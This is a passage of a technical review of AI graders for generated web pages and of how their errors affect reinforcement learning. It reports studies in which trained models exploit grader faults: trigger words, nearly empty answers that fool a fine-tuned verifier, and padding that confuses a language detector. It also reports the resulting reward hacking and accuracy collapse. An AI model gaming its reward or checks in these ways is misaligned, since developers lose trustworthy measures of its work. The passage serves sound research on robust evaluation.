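Graders sometimes reject a page because it uses different words from the rubric. For example, the "Presentation" row should have counted as "Demonstration". In another case, GPT-4.1 accepted a page's categories as equivalent to the differently worded ones in the rubric, but DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-1.5 did not. The graders had been instructed to accept equivalent features, so those that rejected them misapplied the instruction.

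Li and colleagues give examples of this bias but no rate, so its size is unknown. It probably grows with the detail of the rubric, because each specific item adds another phrase the grader can take literally. Some of the machine-written rubrics turned a general request into very specific items. A grader is more likely to wrongly reject a page for lacking "a switch labelled Yearly" than for lacking "a control that shows the yearly prices".

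Specialised models that check mathematical answers have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that these models are more accurate than general language models but miss valid variants of an answer. To measure this bias on web pages, a developer could adapt the audit that gave checkers rewritten answers by renaming the labels on pages that already pass and counting how many the grader then rejects.

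### Leniency

Model-based graders can be too strict as well as too lenient, though people often describe them as lenient. In one mathematics experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On scientific questions with rubrics, a weak grader wrongly accepted 19.8% of items and wrongly rejected 4.4%, judged against a panel of stronger models. A reward model for mathematics, also in the survey, was much stricter, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

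Results for web pages are just as mixed. The grader in *JoyFrontBench* gave slightly higher scores than people on average. In *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for website development with audio and video, the grader scored most components lower than people did, often by about 10 points out of 100. Two of its components had nearly the same agreement rate, but only one of them shows a clear lean:

| Component | Items | Agreement with people | Grader's score minus people's |
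|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right target | 650 | 75.7% | −1.0 points |
| Carrying out the edit | 528 | 76.5% | −10.7 points |

The grader and the people disagreed about 124 items on the edits and 158 on the targets. If every page had the same number of items, the 10.7-point gap on the edits would mean that the grader wrongly rejected about 90 items and wrongly accepted about 34. The disagreements on the targets would split almost evenly between the two kinds of error.

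The evidence available to a grader probably matters more than any general leaning. Models that read code without running it accept many broken controls, while UI-TARS-1.5 rejects many working controls because it fails to operate them. Newer models also make both kinds of mistake. In one *AgentHorizon* case, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a successful run because it concluded that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder. The 33.6% from mathematics therefore isn't a reliable estimate for web pages, and a page grader may not even err in the same direction.

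### Self-preference

A grader may also favour its own output, or output that resembles it. RefCraft's results can be checked for this because its grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the nine models it graded. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini scored 65.0 on following the references, second to Grok 4.6 at 66.3, but came last overall.

Pages generated by the grading model scored well where its visual judgment counts most, and badly on core functions, where browser measurements play a larger part. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but a fair grader would also give these scores to a model that was good at imitating a design and poor at making it work.

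Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 grade pages from 32 of the tasks and found similar patterns in the models' scores. This is reassuring about the overall ranking, but it can't settle this question. The overall score is the smallest of three quantities, and Gemini's was usually low because of its core functions, so extra points for following the references would make little difference to its overall score, whichever model graded the pages.

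A better test compares the grader's scores with people's on two sets of pages, its own and other models'. Suppose people give both sets 60, while Gemini gives its own pages 65 and other models' pages 62. Its scores are 5 points too high for its own pages and 2 points too high for the others, so its self-preference is 3 points. Subtracting the 2 points removes the leniency that applies to every model's pages.

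Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing graders that aren't among the models being tested. Liu, Kou and colleagues (2026) did this for most of their measures of generated product pages in *ProductWebGen*, but they used GPT-4o to grade the images. They considered this safe because GPT-4o doesn't generate any of the images, though in some runs it wrote the descriptions from which an image editor made them. Those images got lower average scores than the ones made from other models' descriptions, so there is no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own work. Choosing an outside grader is easy and sensible, but that grader may still prefer a style that many models share.

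### Why a leaderboard can be right when single verdicts are not

Several page graders rank models much as people do. RefCraft's ranking correlates at 0.89 with a human leaderboard, although its kappa on single items is 0.64. Averaging over many items can produce a good ranking even when the individual verdicts are mediocre. In *WebCompass*, scores by Claude Opus 4.5 correlated with human scores at 0.93 to 0.96, and most models were within one place of their human rank.

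Suppose model A's page is better than model B's in each of 100 pairs, and a grader picks the better page 65% of the time, with each verdict independent of the others. On average, A wins 65 pairs, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.65 × 0.35) = 4.8, so 50 wins is about three standard deviations below the average. The majority of verdicts therefore favours A about 99.9% of the time, even though about 35% of the individual verdicts are wrong.

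The example is generous, because one model's pages are seldom better every time. If A's page is better in only 60 of the 100 pairs, the expected number of wins for A is

60 × 0.65 + 40 × 0.35 = 53

The grader's errors shrink a lead of 60 to 40 to one of 53 to 47. A now wins a majority of the 100 pairs only about 70% of the time, and raising that to about 97% takes about 1,000 pairs. Averaging can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one with few pairs, but it needs many more to separate closely ranked models. In RefCraft, GPT-6 Astra ranks first and Qwen3.8-Max second, but Astra scored higher than Qwen on 38.3% of the tasks and lower on 37.0%. Their order is much less certain than Astra's lead over the last-placed model, which it beat on 71.0% of tasks.

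Averaging also improves scores for single pages if each page has enough items. In *Omni2Web*, the grader agreed with people on 69% to 82% of items, but most of its component scores correlated with theirs at 0.84 to 0.91. The exception was a component for revisions, which had only 122 items and a correlation of 0.36, probably because there were too few items per page for the errors to cancel.

A grader's scores can also correlate highly with people's and still be far off on individual problems. In *JoyFrontBench*, the correlation was 0.81, yet the root-mean-square difference between the grader's scores and people's was 63% of the standard deviation of the human scores. Averaging doesn't help at all if a task passes only when every criterion does, because one wrong rejection then fails the whole task. With the benchmark's pass mark at 80%, this applies to 86.6% of its core tasks, which have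 too few criteria to allow a failure.

### When errors repeat

The 99.9% figure depends on the verdicts being independent. Suppose a grader picks the better page in 95% of ordinary pairs, but in only 30% of pairs where the worse page looks polished and has dead controls. If 46% of pairs are of the second kind, its overall accuracy is still 65%. But if model B always writes polished pages with dead controls, the grader is right in only about 30 of the 100 pairs between A and B. The majority then almost always favours the wrong model, and grading another thousand pairs would only make that result look more certain.

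Even a slight tendency for errors to occur together is costly. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of verdicts, and r is the average correlation between their errors. r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For 100 verdicts with a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives 100 / 5.95, or about 17. The majority of 17 independent verdicts, each with a 65% chance of being right, is right about 90% of the time.

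Adding more graders could help with this if the models have different blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the idea with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It had 1,000 items, and the correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people.

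The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Nine independent graders with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and the best single model reached 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Difficult items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

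People's answers to these items were also correlated, but less so, with 5.8 effective votes. The task is far from web design, and people often disagree about the answers. However, Kohli got almost the same result for the models, 2.0 effective votes, when they chose the better of two responses, which is closer to pairwise grading.

Two other measurements point the same way:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
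|---|---|---|
| 9 models, language tasks | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 open-weight models, preferences between responses | | 3.5 |
| 21 graders, product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The second row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which also compares two graders that differed only in the random seed of their training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so retraining the same model is a poor way to get a second opinion. The third row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, unlike Kohli's. Panels can therefore be worth using, but adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

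None of these panels graded web pages, but WebDevJudge offers an indirect check. It found that two models comparing pages in pairs usually agreed with each other on more than 75% of pairs, and often on more than 80%, although even the best model agreed with people on only 70%. If two graders with 70% accuracy made their errors independently, they would both be right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so they could agree on at most 58%. Ties raise that limit only to roughly two thirds, because nearly every model gets them wrong. The rest of the agreement must come from shared mistakes or from pairs that are hard for every model. If two graders see the same code and opening screenshot and both prefer the page with the dead switch, the second verdict therefore adds little evidence to the first.

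## How grader errors change what a model learns

When a grader's verdicts are used as training rewards, the grader's mistakes affect what the model learns as well as how it scores. Researchers have measured this effect mainly on arithmetic, mathematics and short programs, where they can compare a faulty grader with an exact check. Web pages have no such check, so applying the results to page generators requires some inference.

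### How eight verdicts become one update

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares the outputs for each request as a group, often of four or eight. It converts the reward rᵢ of output i into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

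Suppose the policy writes eight copies of the pricing page and two match the reference, including a working switch. The grader gives 1 to pages it accepts and 0 to pages it rejects. It accepts the two matching pages and a third whose switch slides across without changing the prices. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each accepted page gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each rejected page gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the incorrect page as much as each of the two correct ones.

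| Grader's verdicts | The two matching pages | The page with the false switch | The other five pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 each | −0.58 | −0.58 each |
| Accepts the false switch | +1.29 each | +1.29 | −0.77 each |
| Rejects one matching page | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 each |

Wrongly rejecting a matching page also does harm, because training then discourages a good page. But no faulty page gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces the remaining good page more strongly than before.

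If all eight pages get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A grader that is equally harsh on every page therefore makes the group useless for training, but it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction.

When a grader scores pages from 0 to 100, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a one-point difference into a large advantage. If seven pages get 80 and one gets 81, the page with 81 has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single working page would get among seven broken ones. A one-point grading error can therefore decide which of several nearly equal pages training favours. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey, avoids this problem by leaving out the division.

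### How much random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a grader errs at random, so that every faulty page has the same chance of acceptance and every good page the same chance of rejection. A good page then earns an average reward of 1 − false negative rate, and a faulty page earns an average equal to the false positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

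J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts everything. Statisticians know it as Youden's index. Subtracting the group mean lowers both averages equally, so the difference stays at J. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, turns it into the average gap between a good page's advantage and a faulty page's:

advantage gap = J / σ

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for large groups and use it to predict that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is 0, and gets worse if J is negative. A smaller positive J only slows the improvement. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

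The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write short Python programs. They checked the programs with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of eight. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
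|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. The theory predicts that the noisier runs would eventually catch up, but the runs were too short to show whether they do.

The two settings with J = 0.3 ended at different levels, and σ can explain why. When only 13% of programs are right, the grader with a 70% false negative rate accepts about 4% of all programs, so σ is small and J / σ is 1.56. The grader with a 70% false positive rate accepts about 74%, and J / σ is only 0.68. In groups of eight the difference is much smaller, about 0.75 against 0.60, because the grader with false negatives accepts no program in most groups. The order reverses once most programs are right, which fits another result in the paper, that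 errors disappear faster late in training when the grader has no false negatives.

The same calculation applies to the two graders from WebDevJudge-Unit. From their error rates, J is about 0.46 for GPT-4.1, which read the code, and 0.51 for UI-TARS-1.5, which operated the page. J alone would put UI-TARS-1.5 slightly ahead, but the advantage gap also depends on how many of the policy's pages work:

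| Share of pages that work | J / σ for GPT-4.1 | J / σ for UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 1.08 |

As in the earlier count of their mistakes, UI-TARS-1.5 does better when the page generator is weak, and GPT-4.1 does better when it is strong. With groups of eight, though, GPT-4.1's lead in the last row nearly disappears. All these figures assume that the graders err at random. That is doubtful for both graders and probably further from the truth for GPT-4.1, because a policy can learn to write the plausible but broken code that GPT-4.1 accepts.

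### Errors that the policy can't learn to cause

A grader error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else in the request or the output, such as a format or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid some systematic errors but not random ones, so any false positives it can exploit are systematic.

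Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, mostly studied random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by its average unit-test reward on 90 others. In their main experiment, they flipped all of a group's test results at once, with a chosen probability. At flip rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within about one point of the 0.890 from clean training. However, the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% and above the score dropped substantially.

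The tolerance has a simple explanation. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At a flip rate of 20%, 60% of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction.

Flipping individual results lowers the best score more than flipping the results of whole groups. With a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 for whole-group flips, 0.864 for flips of individual programs' results, and 0.854 for flips of individual test results, compared with 0.900 for clean training. J is 0.8 in every case, but flips within a group also scramble the order of its outputs. Each kind of individual flip had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

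Page graders probably make more errors on individual pages than whole-group reversals. An interactive grader might miss the switch on one page and click it on the next. A whole-group reversal would need something like a rubric item that rewards every page for copying what the user wanted to avoid. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much error a page generator could tolerate.

Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. In one mathematics experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions.

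Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. This is close to grading a web page from its code without opening a browser. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, its score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising.

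A rising reward with a falling true score is a sign of reward hacking, but the researchers did only one run per judge and didn't identify a particular exploit. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results. The smaller judge had lower precision, though this could be partly because the policy trained with it wrote worse programs.

### What a single exploitable error can do

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors deliberately. They trained models on sums such as adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly, and then gave the checker one fault at a time. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly on the first try:

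| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a harmless opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
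| Accepts anything with a word tied to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random cost Qwen 3.4 points. Accepting wrong answers that contained one particular word cost it 85 points.

With the checker that accepted near misses, training reached what the researchers call a plateau. Within about 50 steps, nearly all the policy's answers were close enough to pass. When every answer in a group received the same reward, all the advantages were zero, so the group provided no training signal toward exact answers.

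The two words led to different outcomes because of the habits that went with them. The policy could add the harmless word to an otherwise sound answer, but the other word came with a habit of writing out a calculation the policy couldn't perform and then making up the result. Training reinforced that whole habit, and accuracy collapsed.

To predict which outcome a trigger will cause, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

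C = the average, over outputs that contain the trigger, of the advantage a perfect grader would give them

In the group of eight pricing pages, a perfect grader gives each matching page +1.73 and each faulty one −0.58. Suppose a grader accepts any page with an animated switch. If one matching page and one faulty page have the animation, C is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58, so rewarding animation still partly rewards matching pages. If only faulty pages have it, C is −0.58 and training moves the policy away from matching pages.

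The researchers then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse, and phrases with a positive C mostly led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C tended to disappear before they did harm. For example, two phrases had nearly the same C (−0.13 and −0.14), but accuracy ended at 2% for the one that appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and at 89% for the one that appeared in 5.9%.

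At the start of training, J was roughly 0.87 for the phrase that led to collapse, far better than the 0.3 at which Rad and colleagues' models still improved. A low error rate at the start can therefore be misleading. In another test, the researchers had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the results were worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

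An exploit has to work reliably to ruin training. When the harmful word earned a reward only 50% of the time, the policy stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as it did with a clean checker. At 80%, training was much slower, but accuracy didn't fully collapse.

Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. A page generator could similarly adapt to a grader that fails "Annual" and passes "Yearly", which would do little harm. But if the grader couldn't operate sliders, the policy might stop using them even where they suit the page best. And if the grader rejected every page for some type of request, the policy would learn nothing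 about that type.

### A more accurate grader can be a worse reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the grader that agreed better with people on a test set would have been a bad choice. A developer would normally use that agreement to choose between two graders.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A hand-written checker compared each answer with the known one, and a small language model rechecked the answers it rejected. In one version, they used the small model unchanged. In another, they fine-tuned it to verify answers, which raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

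| Grader used in training | Best average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hand-written checker alone | 55.0% |
| With the original small model | 57.3% |
| With the fine-tuned small model | 55.6% |

To see what was going wrong, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a sample of the policy's answers at each checkpoint. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with human annotators (kappa 0.93), so it was a good independent judge for this task. For about 450 training iterations, GPT-4o and the fine-tuned grader gave similar rewards. Then the fine-tuned grader's rewards jumped, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The policy had learned to produce nearly empty or meaningless answers that the fine-tuned grader accepted.

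Fine-tuning made the small model better at judging ordinary answers but easier to fool with unusual ones. For instance, attacks that opened an answer with misleading text succeeded 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. The test set contained few such answers, so the model's precision and recall on it did not reflect this weakness.

The original small model was also easy to fool, but the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the exploits. If so, a grader that works well with one policy could fail with a stronger one.

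A third kind of grader, which returns a verdict without writing out its reasoning, did much better, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers think that written reasoning gives an answer more ways to influence the verdict. Most page graders write out their reasoning, and RefCraft's has to, so this finding is a reason to test them for the same weakness. But written reasoning may also make their ordinary verdicts more accurate, so the finding doesn't show that they should stop using it.

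### Error rates change as the policy improves

A developer usually measures a grader's error rates once, before training, but the policy's outputs change during training. Precision rises with the share of good pages even if the error rates stay fixed, so rising precision is weak evidence that the grader is working well.

The error rates can also change. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a grader with no reference answer rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, presumably because strong models' mistakes are more convincing. Even if the grader accepted every right output, its J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. The study compared fixed outputs from different models, so it doesn't show that error rates change within a training run.

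In a study of medical answers, a weak judge gave credit for more and more rubric items as training went on, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Huang and colleagues found that hand-written, rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the strong models solved harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

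Error rates don't always rise during training. In another programming study from the survey, some wrong programs passed weak tests, but this didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

For web pages, the most plausible change is that faults become harder to find. A weak page generator might produce a billing switch that does nothing, which a grader can discover with one click. A better generator might get the switch right but calculate the wrong total when a customer selects yearly billing, adds users and applies a discount. Graders already tend to miss faults that take several steps to reach, so their false positive rate would rise even if the generator never learned to exploit the graders.

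### How "good enough" and "collapse" can both be right

Plesner and colleagues say that an imperfect grader is good enough, while Egashira and colleagues report that one small fault ruined a model. Both can be right, because the formula for J assumes that all faulty outputs are equally likely to be accepted.

Suppose a policy writes 100 pricing pages, each with a switch that should change the prices. The switch works on 20 pages, slides without changing the prices on 8, and does nothing on 72. The grader accepts the 28 pages where the switch works or slides, and rejects the rest. It has accepted 8 of the 80 faulty pages, so its false positive rate is 10% and Youden's J is 0.9. Because the grader always accepts a switch that only slides, that fault gets the same reward as a working switch. If the 8 errors had instead been spread at random across the faulty pages, training would soon discourage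 every kind of fault.

As training continues, the dead switches disappear. If the other two kinds of page grow at the same rate, the policy ends with 20 working switches for every 8 false ones, or 71% working. The grader now accepts every page, so its false positive rate is 100%, J is 0, and its scores can no longer improve the policy. If a false switch is easier to write than a working one, the final share of working switches could be much lower than 71%.

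This is also why J can correctly describe a grader's errors at one moment and still fail to predict the outcome. The policy changes which pages the grader grades, and J changes with them.

Even random errors can lower performance lastingly. Many training runs include a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training doesn't fully make up for a noisy grader. A limited training budget can have a similar effect, as it probably did when OLMo lost 13.5 points to random rejections.

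Errors in the reference answers also cause loss. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with a model's own wrong answers. The average loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy can't trigger such errors, but it learns the same mistake from them every time, and more training doesn't average them out.

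### What should hold for web pages

GRPO calculates updates the same way for any task, so it will reinforce a wrongly accepted page as much as a good one. The difference between random and exploitable errors should also apply to web pages, because it comes from how the update works. It may matter more for pages than for arithmetic problems, because a page has far more features for a policy to vary and many known errors of page graders follow a pattern, such as accepting code that looks right or a polished page whose controls don't work.

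The warning about test-set accuracy probably applies here too. RefCraft's kappa of 0.64 measures its grader's agreement with people on pages by models that hadn't trained against it. A policy trained for thousands of steps to raise its RefCraft score would write different pages, and agreement on those could be lower.

Complete collapse seems less likely than a plateau. A mathematics grader was fooled by nearly empty answers, but the equivalent here is a blank page, which a grader with a screenshot should reject, although one with only the code might not. The features that mislead page graders, such as neat styling and plausible click-handling code, are also common on good pages, so their conditional advantage is probably positive. If so, pages would keep looking better while their functions stopped improving, and someone who checked only screenshots would be slow to notice.

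A long rubric limits how many points one exploit can earn, but training can still strongly favour the exploit. When a score is the average of 40 items, a false switch that passes one item adds only 2.5 points. If the eight pages in a group otherwise have equal scores, dividing by the standard deviation gives the page with the false switch an advantage of +2.65, and training favours it over all the others.

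The exact numbers are the least likely to transfer. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models improve even when trained on rewards that contain no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the benchmark's problems. Qwen models may therefore tolerate a bad grader partly because of what they learned in earlier training.

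## Page generators trained on graders' scores

Several research groups have trained page generators on the scores of model-based graders, so there is some direct evidence of how these rewards affect web pages. The evidence is limited because the trained models are small (4 to 14 billion parameters) and researchers usually have to rely on another grader to judge whether the pages improved.

### What the rewards measure

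Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 front-end tasks. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built WebDevJudge.) Their grader, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the page's code and three screenshots. The first shows the page just after loading, and the others show it one and two seconds later. The grader returns one visual score, v, and the reward is

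reward = v × length factor, or 0 if any screenshot is invalid

The length factor discourages repetition. It is 1 for outputs of up to 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000, so an output of 13,000 tokens keeps half its score.

The three screenshots can show an animation that starts by itself, such as price cards fading in. But nothing clicks the billing switch, so the grader could detect a broken one only by reading the code.

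Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write websites of several pages. They considered having an agent click through every site during training, but judged it too slow, too expensive and too unreliable. Instead, the model fills in a fixed template written for React, a library for building interfaces, and its output goes through a cascade of checks. Ordinary code confirms that the required files and commands are present, then installs and builds the site. A site that fails at either stage gets 0 and never reaches the VLM, which saves computing time. For a site that loads, the reward is

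reward = v + γ × f + λ × t

Here v is the score from 0 to 5 that a VLM gives to screenshots of the site's pages. The term f is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if the model wrote its reasoning between the required tags and 0 otherwise. The weights γ and λ are fixed.

Jiang and colleagues call f a functional score, but it only checks whether the browser logs errors when a page loads. A missing feature doesn't cause an error, so a switch with no click handler leaves the log clean. A handler that would crash when clicked also leaves it clean, because the pipeline never clicks it. Suppose both weights are 1 and two pricing pages each get 4.5 from the VLM. One has a switch that does nothing and a clean log, so its reward is 4.5 + 1 + 1 = 6.5. The other has a working switch, but the browser logs an error about a missing icon, so its reward is 5.5.

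Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, did include clicks. The reward for their AesCoder models is a weighted sum of three scores:

- A syntax checker gives the HTML 1 if it passes and −1 if it doesn't.
- GPT-5 scores a screenshot of the full page for its fit to the request, its visual elements and its layout.
- GPT-4o operates the page. It lists possible interactions, picks the most relevant ones, tries them and gives one point for each that works.

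A page loses a point if GPT-4o tests a broken switch or fails to operate a working one. Xiao and colleagues accept that working controls will sometimes be penalized, partly because they think such failures often reveal an unusual or poor design. The penalty is fair for a button that is hard to find, but not for a slider that works well for people when the agent can't operate it.

Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, used similar evidence to train Qwen2.5-14B and MiMo-7B:

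reward = 0.6 × looks + 0.3 × interaction + 0.1 × code

The looks score is a VLM's rating of a screenshot, and the interaction score is the share of attempted actions that succeed. The code score is a small bonus for features such as event handling and a richer component structure. Problems such as invalid output lead to deductions. For each request, the policy writes three candidates and learns from the one with the highest reward. This selection improves the training examples but also favours any candidate that the graders have overrated.

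A related system, *WebGen-Agent*, builds a site in steps and rewards each step with scores based on screenshots and on an agent's tests. A fault can then lower the reward for the step that introduced it.

### Rewarding only looks or only clicks

Tsai and colleagues also trained a separate version on each part of their reward. The version trained only on looks produced attractive pages that often didn't work. The version trained only on interaction had the highest share of successful actions, but its pages were visually plain. The version trained only on the code score kept producing pages that built successfully, but they were neither attractive nor very interactive.

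This is the clearest example from web pages of a partial grader shaping what a policy produces, and the scoring rules suggest why it happened. The interaction score is

interaction = successful actions / attempted actions

The agent proposes these actions after looking at the finished page, so it can't test a control that the policy left out. A pricing page with one working button can score 1, while a fuller page with a billing switch, a menu and an order form might pass nine of ten actions and score 0.9. Leaving out the switch is safer than building one that might fail. AesCoder's rule counts successes instead of dividing them by attempts. It gives the fuller page the higher score if the agent tries enough actions, so it would probably encourage extra controls.

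Half of the basic points in the looks score are for visible components, ranging from a few buttons to a rich set of tables, tabs and filters. Because the VLM is given only a screenshot, training on this score rewards a policy for adding controls even if they aren't connected to anything.

Tsai and colleagues present the comparison as a chart without exact values. They measured the results with the same kinds of score that they used as rewards, so it isn't surprising that the version trained on looks did well on looks. The more useful finding is that improvement on one measure didn't carry over to the other. Changing the weights gave a similar trade-off. As they moved weight from looks to interaction, the share of pages that passed every proposed action rose from about 28% to 37%, while the highest visual scores came with a weight of 0.8 on looks.

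The main WebUIProof test is better evidence because its tests are fixed in advance and don't depend on which controls a page happens to have. An agent carries them out and judges each as fully, partly or not completed. Accuracy counts a full completion as 1 and a partial one as 0.5, and a page that doesn't build gets nothing. The last column below divides accuracy by the share of pages that built:

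| Policy, general web pages | Pages that built | Accuracy, all pages | Accuracy, built pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 26.1% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, looks reward | 58.6% | 38.8% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, combined reward | 63.9% | 41.8% | 65% |
| MiMo-7B before reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 23.8% | 58% |
| MiMo-7B, looks reward | 48.6% | 27.1% | 56% |
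| MiMo-7B, combined reward | 59.8% | 33.4% | 56% |

The combined reward gave the highest accuracy for both models, mostly because more of their pages built. Among the pages that built, the combined reward was no better than the looks reward. This comparison may slightly understate its benefit, since the extra pages that built could come from harder requests.

A second set of 70 tasks, which asked for interactive 3D simulations, avoids most of this problem because nearly every page loaded. On these tasks, Qwen scored only 0.9 points higher with the combined reward than with the looks reward (37.4% against 36.5%), and MiMo only 1.4 points higher (20.1% against 18.8%). Rewarding clicks seems to have helped, but at a weight of 0.3 it did little to make the controls on a loaded page work better.

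The ReLook experiments allow a similar comparison with hand-written tests. Li and colleagues trained both the full system and a simpler version that received the visual reward but didn't learn to revise its pages. The table shows a visual score on 300 tasks and the pass rate on unit tests from another benchmark, FullStack-Bench-Html. The results for the full system are without help from the grader at test time.

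| Policy | Visual score (0–100) | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 21.6 | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, visual reward only | 24.9 | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full ReLook | 25.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 21.0 | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, visual reward only | 21.7 | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full ReLook | 22.3 | 63.8% |

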